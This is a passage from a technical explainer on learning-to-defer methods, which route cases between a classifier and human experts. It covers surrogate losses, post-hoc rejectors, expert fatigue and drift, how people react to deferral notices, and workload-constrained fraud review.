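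Realisable consistency isn't sufficient either. Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss of Madras and colleagues to several classes and proved that the extended loss is realisably consistent but not consistent. When they trained a network with it on CIFAR-10, the system learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant.

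*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) shows that training the classifier and rejector together can be computationally hard even with a well-chosen loss. If a straight-line boundary can classify the training data perfectly, the standard method of linear programming finds one quickly. But when a straight-line rejector must be learned as well, no algorithm with a running time polynomial in the size of the problem can guarantee an error rate meaningfully below 50%, even if a perfect classifier-rejector pair exists. This result holds unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which few theorists believe.

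The proof uses an expert who refuses every claim. The system pays a claim only if the rejector keeps it and the classifier approves it, so the claims it pays lie in the overlap of two regions with straight boundaries. A fast method for training the pair would also solve the problem of learning such an overlap from examples, which was already known to be hard.

The problem can be solved exactly on a moderate amount of data, even though it is hard in the worst case. Mozannar and colleagues state it as a mixed-integer linear programme, in which the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. For claim $i$, let $r_i=1$ if the system defers and $t_i=1$ if the classifier is wrong. The system makes a classifier error when $t_i(1-r_i)=1$, but a linear programme can't contain a product of two variables. They replace the product with a variable $\varphi_i$ that must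 be at least $t_i-r_i$ and at least 0. The solver makes $\varphi_i$ as small as the constraints allow, so $\varphi_i$ equals 1 only when the classifier is wrong about a claim the system hasn't deferred. Capping the share of deferred claims, or requiring equal error rates for two groups, takes one more linear constraint.

For larger problems they propose a loss called RealizableSurrogate:

$$L_{\mathrm{RS}}=-2\log\big(a_y+\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,s\big).$$

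When the clerk gets a claim right and the model puts all its output on deferral, $s=1$ and $a_y=0$. The new loss is then 0, whereas Mozannar and Sontag's is infinite because it contains $-\log a_y$. With the new loss, the model need not learn to classify claims that the clerk handles well, and it can use its limited flexibility on other claims without needing the weight $\alpha$.

RealizableSurrogate is realisably consistent for linear models and many neural networks. It isn't convex, so training can settle in a local minimum that isn't the lowest point. A convex loss that provably solved the linear problem would contradict the hardness result. In experiments where a perfect linear pair existed, the exact programme and RealizableSurrogate came close to zero error, but the earlier methods didn't. On 1,000 noisier cases, where the lowest achievable error was 7.5%, the exact programme reached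 11.2%, RealizableSurrogate 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%.

A classifier that is free to ignore the deferred cases during training may do poorly if it ever has to decide them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest adding ordinary cross-entropy on every case to the training loss, which gives the classifier more to learn from but loses the guarantee.

They could not determine whether RealizableSurrogate was also consistent in the original sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, and placed it in a family of losses with both properties. One member of the family also allows for a review cost $c$. Its expected value at $x$ works out as

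$$1-\sum_y\eta_y a_y-(q-c)\,s.$$

This loss is lowest when all the output goes to the option with the largest weight. In the running example, a review cost of 0.05 gives weights of 0.6 for paying, 0.4 for refusing and 0.75 for deferring, so the ideal output is $s=1$. Minimising the loss therefore gives the optimal rule, including the review cost. But the output would also be 1 if deferring had only slightly more weight than paying, so it can't be used to estimate the expert's accuracy. An organisation that has to rank cases for a limited number of reviews would do better with one-vs-all or the asymmetric softmax.

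On real data, the two guarantees have so far made little difference to accuracy. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six losses on three datasets. System accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 92.2% on hate speech, from 66.0% to 66.8% on predicting reoffending, and from 96.3% to 96.8% on CIFAR-10 images with human labels. Repeated runs of a single loss often varied by as much. On CIFAR-10, the classifier decided between 64% and 68% of images itself with earlier losses, and about 77% with the two new variants. The choice of loss seems to matter most for simple models. For other models, it seems to affect the expert's workload more than the number of errors.

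### Why review costs and extra experts can weaken the classifier

Joint training can also make the classifier *underfit*, meaning that it fails to learn patterns in its training data. Narasimhan and colleagues found in 2022 that this happens when deferring carries a penalty, according to *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

Mozannar and Sontag's loss for general costs shows the cause. It weights each option by how far its cost falls below the highest cost. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, a review costs 0.05, and the expert is wrong about a case. Deferring then costs 1.05, any wrong answer costs 1 and the correct answer costs 0. The correct answer gets a weight of 1.05, but each of the 99 wrong answers also gets 0.05, or 4.95 in total. Training therefore pushes the output for the correct answer towards only 17.5%. That is still higher than the output for any other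 option, so the loss remains consistent, but a network with limited data gets a much weaker signal about which answer is correct.

With several experts, the same weakness appears even if reviews are free. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extends both the softmax and the one-vs-all loss to this setting and proves that both remain consistent. The softmax version has one deferral output per expert, and when this loss is minimized, the denominator $1+q$ becomes 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. A bad estimate of one expert's accuracy therefore distorts the estimates for the others. One-vs-all avoids this by giving each expert a separate yes-or-no classifier.

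The growing denominator also brings the outputs for different answers closer together. With one clerk who is right 80% of the time, the outputs for paying and refusing in the running example are 0.333 and 0.222. With ten such clerks, the denominator is 9 and the outputs are 0.067 and 0.044, so the gap shrinks from 0.111 to 0.022 even though the claim is no harder to judge. Liu and colleagues showed the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by adding simulated experts who each specialised in five breeds of dog. Each new expert increased what the group as a whole could get right, but the classifier got worse and eventually reduced the system's accuracy.

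Liu and colleagues propose rewarding only one expert per case, the one with the highest current score among those who were right. They call the method PiCCE and prove that it is consistent. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) object that training then lowers the scores of the other experts who were right, so one expert's early lead can become permanent.

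The theorem and the objection are compatible. Suppose two clerks are right on 80% and 70% of one type of claim, independently of each other. If the system starts out favoring the better clerk, she is rewarded for the 80% of claims she gets right, and her colleague for the 14% that only he gets right. If it starts out favoring him, he is rewarded for 70% and she for 24%. The loss is lower in the first case, which is why the method is consistent. But the second case is a local minimum, and a system that reaches it in training will keep choosing the worse clerk.

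Montreuil and colleagues replace the shared set of options with a softmax for the answers and an independent yes-or-no output for each expert. They report that, of the methods they compared, only theirs both stayed stable as experts were added and beat a classifier working alone on every real dataset. The loss for the answers no longer depends on the experts. The classifier and the experts' outputs can still influence each other through the layers they share, but training no longer encourages the classifier to specialise in the cases that the experts get wrong. That specialisation was the original argument for joint training, but the results suggest that a flexible classifier loses little without it.

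### Adding a rejector to a finished model

Narasimhan and colleagues responded to the underfitting with a *post-hoc* method, which trains the classifier in the ordinary way and estimates the deferral rule afterwards. They returned to staged training because a classifier trained without the expert or the review cost can't be made worse by either.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes a simple version for cascades, in which one model passes hard cases to a second model that uses more compute. Engineers take cases that the first model was not trained on and give each a value $z$: 1 if only the second model was right, $-1$ if only the first was, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. They then train a small model to predict $z$ from the first model's outputs. The prediction estimates how much deferring would improve accuracy, so the system can defer whenever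 the estimated improvement is large enough to justify using the second model. The same procedure works with a clerk in place of the second model.

When reviews are free and there is only one expert, *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) proves that learning when to defer reduces to ordinary yes-or-no classification on the cases where exactly one of the classifier and the expert is right. Suppose that, out of 1,000 claims, the classifier and the clerk both get 780 right and 50 wrong, only the clerk is right on 120, and only the classifier is right on 50. The choice of who decides affects just 170 claims. A perfect rejector would reach 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for the classifier alone and 90% for the clerk alone. A file of 1,000 past decisions may therefore contain fewer than 200 examples that are useful for training the rejector.

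Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) give post-hoc methods a firmer theoretical basis in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. They imagine reweighting the data in two ways, once towards cases the model handles well and once towards cases the expert handles well. They train a scorer to estimate the ratio between the two reweighted distributions, then compare that estimate with a threshold to decide whether to defer. Depending on how they define the distributions, the result is either Chow's rule or a rule that accounts for the expert's performance. Because the threshold is separate from the scorer, an organisation can change it without retraining when reviews become more expensive.

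When there are several experts, *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), also by Mao, Mohri and Zhong, provides losses with both kinds of consistency, for joint training and for a classifier that is already fixed. Their earlier two-stage method was realisably consistent only if deferring had a constant cost, a condition that excludes experts who are right on some cases and wrong on others. When the classifier is fixed, the guarantee concerns only the best rejector for it and cannot improve the classifier itself.

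When users can't retrain a large pretrained model, a post-hoc rejector is the natural choice and often the only one. The bounds of Charusaie and colleagues suggest that giving up joint training loses little when the classifier is very flexible, but they compare ways of training a classifier and don't measure how well a particular finished model complements a given person. A post-hoc rejector is also easy to replace when a new clerk arrives.

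In an intermediate case, engineers with access to a network's internal representations can freeze the network and train only a new final layer. This layer is a linear model, so limited flexibility may again be a problem. Mozannar and colleagues had this use in mind for their exact programme and their loss. Training the final layer and the rejector together is then worth trying, particularly if the clerk is strong on the cases that a linear layer handles badly.

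A post-hoc rejector can learn only from its inputs. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* notes that if the first model's outputs do not predict when the second will be right, the learned rule may be no better than a threshold on confidence. For example, to keep a Polish bill away from a clerk who can't read it, the rejector needs the bill, or at least its language, as an input.

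## Human experts who err, tire and differ

All the methods so far estimate the expert's accuracy, $q(x)$, from records of past decisions. They usually assume that one fixed expert decided every training case and that this expert's pattern of errors stays the same once the system is in use. For an insurer, this means that one clerk judged every claim in the file and will also receive the deferred claims. It also means that she is as accurate at five in the afternoon as at nine in the morning, and that she judges a claim the same way whether or not she knows the software passed it on. Researchers have mostly relaxed these assumptions one at a time.

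### Learning from few decisions

Suppose a clerk is right on 80% of some type of claim. An estimate of her accuracy from 50 past decisions will typically be off by nearly 6 percentage points, and one from 20 decisions by about 9. With a review cost of 5 points, errors this large can easily reverse the choice between keeping a claim and deferring it.

The shortage is worse with several experts, because standard training requires each of them to have judged every case. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) fills the gaps with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating missing values and refitting the model to those estimates. The system contains a model of each expert as well as the classifier and the rejector. For each claim a clerk never saw, it estimates how likely she would have been to give each answer. It starts with the current model of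 that clerk and shifts the estimate towards the correct answer, with a larger shift if the rejector is more likely to send her the claim. The system then refits all its parts and repeats the process. The shift could overstate the accuracy of an expert to whom the rejector already tends to send claims, so the method still needs enough real decisions to correct the estimates.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this by deleting 30% to 70% of the experts' decisions from several datasets. They scored each system by its average accuracy over all ways of dividing the work between classifier and experts. With two simulated experts, the new method's score fell from 75.4 with complete records to 71.2 with 70% of decisions missing. A system that used only the recorded decisions fell to 67.7. An older method, which trains a model to imitate each expert and treats its predictions as real decisions, scored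 65.5 to 66.5. With two real pathologists classifying colon tissue and 70% of decisions missing, the new method scored 88.4, compared with 87.1 for the system that used only recorded decisions.

The new method also gave an odd result with eight real annotators, who had labelled microscope images of mouse bone. It scored 83.1 with 70% of their decisions missing but only 79.6 with all of them. The annotators were all about 80% to 85% accurate, and their accuracy on the training images was a poor guide to their accuracy on the test images. With complete records, training favoured the person who had happened to do best. An insurer with eight similar clerks could likewise favour the one with the best record, which would be partly luck.

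### A new person on shift

A clerk who joined this morning has no record at all. The simplest solution is to treat her as the average clerk, which works badly if clerks differ. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, instead give the rejector a description of the person on duty, $e$. Ignoring review costs, the system defers when

$$p(x)\le q(x,e),$$

where $q(x,e)$ is that person's chance of being right.

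The description comes from a *context set*, a small sample of cases with known correct answers that the new expert has already decided. A radiologist, for example, could read some old scans before her shift. One version of the method briefly retrains the system on this sample. The other needs no retraining. It converts each case, together with the correct answer and the expert's answer, into a list of numbers and gives the rejector the average of these lists. But an average can hide that a clerk who is poor overall is reliable on dental bills for cats. Tailor and colleagues therefore add an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to sample cases that resemble the current one.

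A simulation illustrates the benefit of adapting the deferral rule to each expert. Its three simulated experts answer yes-or-no questions correctly 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and the classifier can only guess on one group of cases. A rule trained for the average expert deferred too often to the worst expert and too rarely to the best. The adaptive rule never deferred to the worst expert and sent the best expert every case in that group.

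The experts were again simulated in tests on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions. Each knew between one and five categories perfectly and was right with probability $p$ on the others. Tailor and colleagues trained the system with ten experts, then replaced five of them with new ones and supplied context sets of 50 or 140 cases. The advantage over the average-expert rule was largest when the experts had little in common, and it shrank as $p$ rose and the experts became more alike. Whether a context set is worth collecting therefore depends on how much real colleagues differ, which can't be measured with simulated experts. If a claim takes ten minutes, 50 practice claims would take a clerk more than a working day.

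A later method for unseen experts, EA-L2D, describes a person by an estimated accuracy for each class. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) found that it did poorly on photographs in 100 classes, and attributed this to how it counts correct answers class by class. With a sample of 50 cases, at least half of the 100 classes have no examples.

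If a new expert has no context set, the averaging version of Tailor and colleagues' system keeps nearly 99% of cases. They consider this safe because the system has no information about the person, but that seems doubtful when the classifier is weak. A dermatologist with no record is probably still a better judge of a puzzling lesion than a model whose accuracy is close to chance. Their other suggestion, to fall back on a rule for the average expert, works better when the classifier is weak.

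### Accuracy that changes during the day

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. When accuracy changes this much, the deferral rule needs a time-dependent probability that the expert is right, $q_t(x)$. Suppose the classifier is 85% sure of a claim, and a review is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than 5 percentage points. The system should defer the claim at 10 a.m., when the clerk is right on such claims 92% of the time, and keep it at 5 p.m., when the clerk is right 80% of the time.

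Mou and colleagues implement this in two ways. One trains a separate deferral output for each position in the working session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from case to case and receives as input whether the expert was right the last time the system deferred. Neither method assumes a particular shape for the decline.

For their main experiment they took the accuracy curves of three real people who had labelled small photographs, and simulated experts who followed those curves over 50 images. They also replayed the 200 answers that each person had actually given:

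| Annotator | Accuracy with a rule that ignores time | Accuracy with the recurrent network | Gain when replaying real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 points |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |

The replay matters because a real person's errors depend on the image as well as the time, whereas the simulated expert's errors depend only on the time. The first two gains were statistically significant, but 200 answers were too few to confirm the third.

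Most of the improvement came from learning how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. For annotator 454, it added 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy. A company could therefore get most of the benefit by knowing how its reviewers' accuracy normally changes through the day, without scoring each decision as it arrives. This would also limit the use of such scores to monitor workers, a risk that Mou and colleagues raise.

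Their other experts were entirely simulated. For chest X-rays, they based a radiologist's accuracy on a study of how residents tire over a working week, then exaggerated the changes to make the methods easier to compare. The recurrent network raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. AUROC is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen image with the finding a higher score than one without it. Because of the exaggerated changes, this gain is probably larger than a hospital could expect. On tweets that might contain hate speech, the gains were 0.9 to 1.4 points across three invented accuracy curves.

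In these experiments the expert tires as time passes, whoever decides the cases. Zhang and colleagues model fatigue as a result of the deferrals themselves. Let $n$ be the number of cases the expert has reviewed so far. Her accuracy rises from $w_0$ to a peak $w_{\text{peak}}$ at $n_{\text{peak}}$ cases, then falls towards a floor $w_{\text{base}}$:

$$w(n)=\begin{cases}w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{n}{n_{\text{peak}}}\right)^2 & \text{while warming up},\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(n-n_{\text{mid}})}} & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

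Here $n_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint of the decline and $k$ controls its steepness. In a session of 100 cases, one of their example curves starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 5 reviews, and falls to 85% after about 38 reviews and 73% after 60.

Under this model, the decision to defer must take into account the expert's accuracy on later cases as well as whether she or the classifier is more likely to be right on the current one. Suppose the clerk is 6 percentage points more likely than the classifier to be right on a claim, but the extra review lowers her accuracy by half a point on each of the next 20 claims she receives. Deferring then prevents 0.06 errors on average now but causes 0.1 later. Zhang and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a total reward, here the number of correct decisions in the whole session. Penalties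 keep the number of deferrals within chosen limits.

Their system, FALCON, was more accurate than four methods that assume a constant expert, at every deferral rate and on all four image datasets. The human was simulated throughout, even on datasets that include real annotators' labels. On photographs in 100 classes, the classifier was right 65% of the time, while the expert started at 70% to 90% and could fall to 40% to 50%. The simulation was therefore designed so that the better decision-maker changed during a long session. FALCON also coped with fatigue curves that were not used in training, but these came from the same formula. The formula allows no recovery within a session, although the residents on whom Mou and colleagues based their X-ray experiment partly recovered after midday breaks.

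A system observes experts only on the cases it defers to them, so if it stops deferring to a tired clerk, it can't find out that she has recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a pool of experts who come and go and whose reliability may change. After each case, the paper's system learns only whether the option it chose was right, so with a small probability it picks at random among all the possible answers and the experts on duty, to learn about options it would otherwise neglect.

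They prove that, under certain conditions, the total excess loss over $T$ cases, compared with the best single linear rule chosen in hindsight, grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The bound on the average excess per case therefore shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, falling tenfold between a thousand cases and a million. The linear rule can account for an expert's fatigue only if its inputs include something like the hours since the shift began. Random choices are also hard to accept in a clinic, where they would occasionally mean issuing a random diagnosis. Mou and colleagues' suggestion, to defer an occasional extra case to check on the expert, requires only an extra review.

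### How people react to a deferral

Even a fresh clerk with a long record may behave differently once software starts handing her cases. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to determine whether a picture contained an animal, which could be a speck on the horizon. They showed 198 online participants 80 pictures that a model had deferred, having selected them so that the model was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 pictures in each of four conditions:

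| Shown with the picture | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| A notice that the model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 57% |
| Both | about 59% |

The notice helped, perhaps because participants inferred that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. The prediction lowered accuracy overall, even though it was right as often as it was wrong. Compared with showing nothing, showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. Bondi and colleagues' explanation is that pictures that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. Most participants already agreed with the model when it was right, so they had little to gain from its prediction, but they were close to guessing when it was wrong and were easily misled.

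On these figures, showing the prediction would help only if the model were right on more than 63% of deferred pictures. This is hard to achieve because a deferral rule selects the cases on which the model is unreliable. In the full test set, the model was right on 57.7% of the pictures it deferred. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the pattern to hold for every task. When two wildlife experts took the same survey, the notice helped both, but the other effects differed somewhat.

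Telling people that a model is deferring to them can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which may be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. The clinicians decided three cases unaided and then six with a model's help. One group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and showed "the model defers to you" instead.

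For the conditions on which the model was unreliable, clinicians' treatment decisions were 62% accurate unaided and 50% accurate when they saw the wrong predictions. Hiding those predictions restored only part of the lost accuracy and changed the kind of error clinicians made. When they saw the notice, they withheld needed treatment significantly more often than when they were unaided. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although each had first confirmed that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The order of the cases may also have contributed, since the unaided ones always came first.

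These reactions undermine a deferral rule trained on unaided decisions. The rule compares the classifier's accuracy with $q_0(x)$, the expert's accuracy when working alone, but it should use $q_1(x)$, her accuracy after a deferral. Suppose the classifier is right on 77% of some group of patients, and a physician is right on 80% when unaided but 74% after seeing the notice. If reviews are free, the rule defers the whole group, which lowers accuracy by 3 points instead of raising it by 3. If the notice makes people more careful, as in the Serengeti experiment, the rule defers too few cases.

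Harm can also increase while accuracy stays the same. Suppose physicians working alone undertreat 10 patients in 100 and overtreat 10, and with the notice they undertreat 15 and overtreat 5. They are 80% accurate either way, but if undertreating a patient is three times as bad as overtreating one, the total harm rises from 40 to 50.

Retraining on decisions made after deployment solves only part of this, because the new records cover only the cases the system already defers. For the cases it keeps, engineers still have only the old, unaided decisions. A better source would be a trial that defers a random sample of all cases and shows the expert the same notice and screen as in actual use.

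### Choosing the advice and correcting the answer

If what people see changes how well they decide, a system can choose what to show them. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train one policy to choose both an expert and a source of advice for that expert, or no advice. Before seeing the advice, the policy adds up the expected loss, the expert's fee and the price of the advice for each pair, then picks the pair with the lowest total.

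The usual clerk gets only 60% of the Polish bills right, but would get 95% right with a translation that costs 0.03. A colleague who reads some Polish gets 90% right. With a review cost of 0.05 for either person, the total cost is 0.45 for the usual clerk alone, 0.15 for the colleague and 0.13 for the usual clerk with a translation. Ordinary deferral would choose the colleague, even though the usual clerk with a translation has a lower cost.

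Montreuil and colleagues prove that a natural way to train such a policy, multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice, can lead to the wrong expert even with unlimited data. Suppose the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The first expert without advice is the best choice. But one version of the multiplied loss scores each expert by $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are the two penalties. This gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the best expert looks worse because of a high-penalty option that nobody would use.

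Their alternative predicts each pair's error rate separately for cases that a reference expert gets right without advice and cases that the expert gets wrong. If the reference expert errs on 20% of cases, and a pair errs on 10% of the cases the expert gets right and 60% of those the expert gets wrong, the pair's overall error rate is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.2$. The method uses every training record, including those for which nobody obtained the advice. On a fact-checking task where the advice was passages from a search engine, its average cost was 0.576, against 0.584 for a standard method. On fraud detection, it was 0.253 against 0.258.

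The experts in both tests were models, so the tests did not capture how people may resent advice or trust it too much. The four conditions in the Serengeti experiment amount to four choices of advice for people, and the best was a bare notice, which took no extra effort to provide. Engineers would have to test how much each kind of advice helps the people who will receive it, since information that is accurate on average can still make their decisions worse.

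A system can also adjust the expert's answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* gives the example of a forecaster who tracks changes in temperature well but always predicts too high. Suppose her forecasts are 3 degrees too high and otherwise off by about 1 degree, so her average squared error is $3^2+1^2=10$. Suppose also that the system's own squared error is 4 and that each request for a forecast adds a penalty of 1. A system that must accept her answer should never ask, because its total loss would be 11 instead of 4. If the system can subtract 3 degrees from her forecast, the total loss from asking falls to 2, so it should always ask.

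More generally, if the system's own prediction is $h$ and the expert answers $m$, the final prediction is

$$\hat y=m+\Delta(m-h).$$

The correction $\Delta$ depends on how far the two disagree, and the system sets it before asking for the answer. The system learns one correction from each expert's own history and another from all the experts together, then weights the two by how well they have worked for that expert. Early in training, a useful expert can look bad only because the correction is still poor, and a system that stopped asking would never improve the correction. The method therefore favours experts whose corrected answers might still be worth the cost of asking. On four streams of test data, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used the experts' answers uncorrected.

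Correcting experts' answers changes which experts are worth consulting. Tailor and colleagues' adaptive rule never defers to a simulated expert who is right on 1% of yes-or-no questions, although reversing that expert's answers would make 99% of them right. A system that reverses the answers is consulting the expert rather than deferring, which matters if the purpose is to make a person accountable for the outcome.

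The method also requires knowing the true outcome after every case, which an insurer rarely does, and it assumes that asking for an answer doesn't change the answer. That assumption is reasonable for a weather forecast, but less so for a clerk who estimates repair costs. If she discovers that the software always takes 20% off her figures, she can add 25% to the next one.

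## The price of review and the limits of reviewers' time

A fixed review cost, such as the 0.05 in the insurance examples, implies that the insurer can always get one more review at the same cost. Within a single day it usually can't. If the clerk can review only the 100 most worthwhile of the day's 1,000 claims, any other claim would have to offer a larger gain from review than the 100th to take its place.

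To see where the price comes from, let $g_i=q(x_i)-p(x_i)$ be the expected gain from reviewing claim $i$, let $r_i$ be 1 if the system defers the claim and 0 if it doesn't, and let $B$ be the number of review slots. The system should make $\sum_i r_i g_i$ as large as possible while using no more than $B$ slots. Suppose we drop the limit and charge a price $\pi$ for every slot instead. The system then maximises

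$$\sum_i r_i\,(g_i-\pi),$$

which it can do one claim at a time, by deferring whenever $g_i>\pi$. At the right price just $B$ claims pass (apart from ties), and they are the same claims that a ranking would pick. Economists call $\pi$ a *shadow price*. Nobody pays it, but it measures how many errors one more slot would prevent.

The price depends on all the claims that compete for the clerk's time, so it moves from day to day even if she and the classifier stay the same:

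| Day | Claims with gain 0.30 | Claims with gain 0.12 | Claims with gain 0.02 | Price of a slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 100 | 850 | 0.12 |
| After a storm | 150 | 100 | 750 | 0.30 |
| Quiet | 40 | 30 | 930 | 0.02 |

If the insurer defers every claim with a gain of at least 0.12, which is roughly right on an ordinary day, the clerk gets 250 claims after a storm and may spend the morning on the less useful ones. On a quiet day she gets 70, and 30 slots go unused. Flexible hours would help, because each slot moved from the quiet day to the stormy one prevents 0.28 more errors, which is the difference in price between the two days.

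The system can calculate the day's price only after all the claims are in. It can rank claims in batches, which makes people wait, or use a forecast price and raise it when review slots fill faster than expected.

### Fraud review with unequal costs and separate workloads

A team of reviewers needs a price for each person's time. Suppose two fraud analysts, Ana and Ben, each have time for one case. Ana would be right about the first case with probability 0.95 and Ben with probability 0.90. For the second case, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60. A system that takes the cases in order gives the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for an average of 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the assignments raises the average to 1.80. Setting the price of Ana's time between 0.05 and 0.30 above Ben's produces the better assignment, because it sends Ana only the case on which she is much better than Ben.

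Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system called DeCCaF that accounts for limits on reviewers' workloads. A classifier estimates the probability that an application for a bank account is fraudulent, and a second model estimates the probability that a particular analyst would judge it correctly. A solver then takes a batch of applications, with a limit on how many each analyst can review, and searches for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions. Only this last step uses the limits, so the bank needn't retrain anything when an analyst is off sick.

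The second model covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input. It can therefore learn from records in which only one analyst judged each case, which is what a bank normally has. When it has few decisions from any one analyst, it can use what the analysts have in common.

In the main setting, refusing an honest applicant costs 0.057 times as much as letting a fraud through, so one missed fraud is as bad as about 17.5 wrong refusals. If the probability of fraud is $f$, accepting has an expected cost of $f$ and refusing has an expected cost of $0.057(1-f)$, so refusing has the lower expected cost once $f$ exceeds 5.4%. To account for this difference, DeCCaF multiplies the training loss on each past case by the cost of getting that case wrong.

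The weighting works for choosing between options on one application, but it needs a correction when applications compete for an analyst's time. The weighted models output probabilities for an imaginary population in which costly cases are more common. To turn these probabilities back into costs, the solver should multiply each by the application's average stake, $f+0.057(1-f)$, where $f$ is the probability of fraud. The stake is 0.53 when that probability is 50% and 0.066 when it is 1%, so the same improvement in the output is worth about eight times as much on the first application. The objective that Alves and colleagues give for the solver omits this factor, so the system may be missing some savings.

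The tests of DeCCaF used synthetic applications modelled on a real bank's, and 1.1% of them were fraudulent. An alert model, set to flag either 5% or 15% of the honest applications, first picked out suspicious ones. Each alert then went to the classifier or to one of nine simulated analysts, whose chance of error depended on the application's details and the alert model's score. The system trained on about 2,900 past decisions per analyst.

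DeCCaF had four baselines: refusing every flagged application, letting the classifier decide them all, assigning them at random, and the one-vs-all method of Verma and colleagues, adapted to unequal costs. The adapted method gives each alert to the analyst with the highest estimated accuracy who still has a free slot. The table leaves out blanket refusal, which never did noticeably better than the classifier. Costs are per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1:

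| Honest applications flagged | Wrong refusals as bad as one missed fraud | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

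Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4%, which is about DeCCaF's margin over the stronger baselines. DeCCaF saved between 18% and 31% compared with the classifier alone, and it was significantly better than one-vs-all in five of the six settings. The exception was the setting in the first row, where the second model ranked the analysts' chances of being right less accurately than random guessing would.

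The researchers attribute DeCCaF's advantage over the one-vs-all baseline to its shared model of the team. But DeCCaF also optimises over the whole batch, while the baseline assigns cases one by one, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also doesn't test how much to automate, because the classifier had to take about a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst. In practice, a classifier could take any number.

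Optimal assignment can also be unfair to the best analyst. If she gets the hardest cases, her error rate rises, and a manager who compares error rates will underrate her. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging them on those. The same cases would also help retrain the system.

An earlier benchmark from largely the same group gave less encouraging results. Tests of this kind need many decisions by many identifiable people, but Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, found only two suitable public datasets of real decisions. One has 4,374 chest X-rays, and the other has 1,471 tweets with an average of 87 labels per worker. They therefore simulated 50 fraud analysts. Some rely heavily on the model's score, some use only a few details of an application, and some are especially likely to refuse older customers. Feedzai, the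 fraud-detection company where most of the researchers work, has since announced a version with 30,000 cases, which it calls "real-world", though the 2023 applications were synthetic.

FiFAR includes a table of how many cases each analyst can review from each batch. The batches contain 250 or 5,000 cases, the team can review at most 20% or 50% of them, and in some scenarios half the analysts are absent. The simplest method rejected the most suspicious 5% of applications, assigned the next most suspicious to analysts at random until their slots ran out, and accepted the rest. With all four types of analyst in the pool, its loss was between 746 and 768, compared with 918 for the model alone. A method that estimated each analyst's errors and optimised the assignment over the batch did worse than random assignment, with a loss between 765 and 789.

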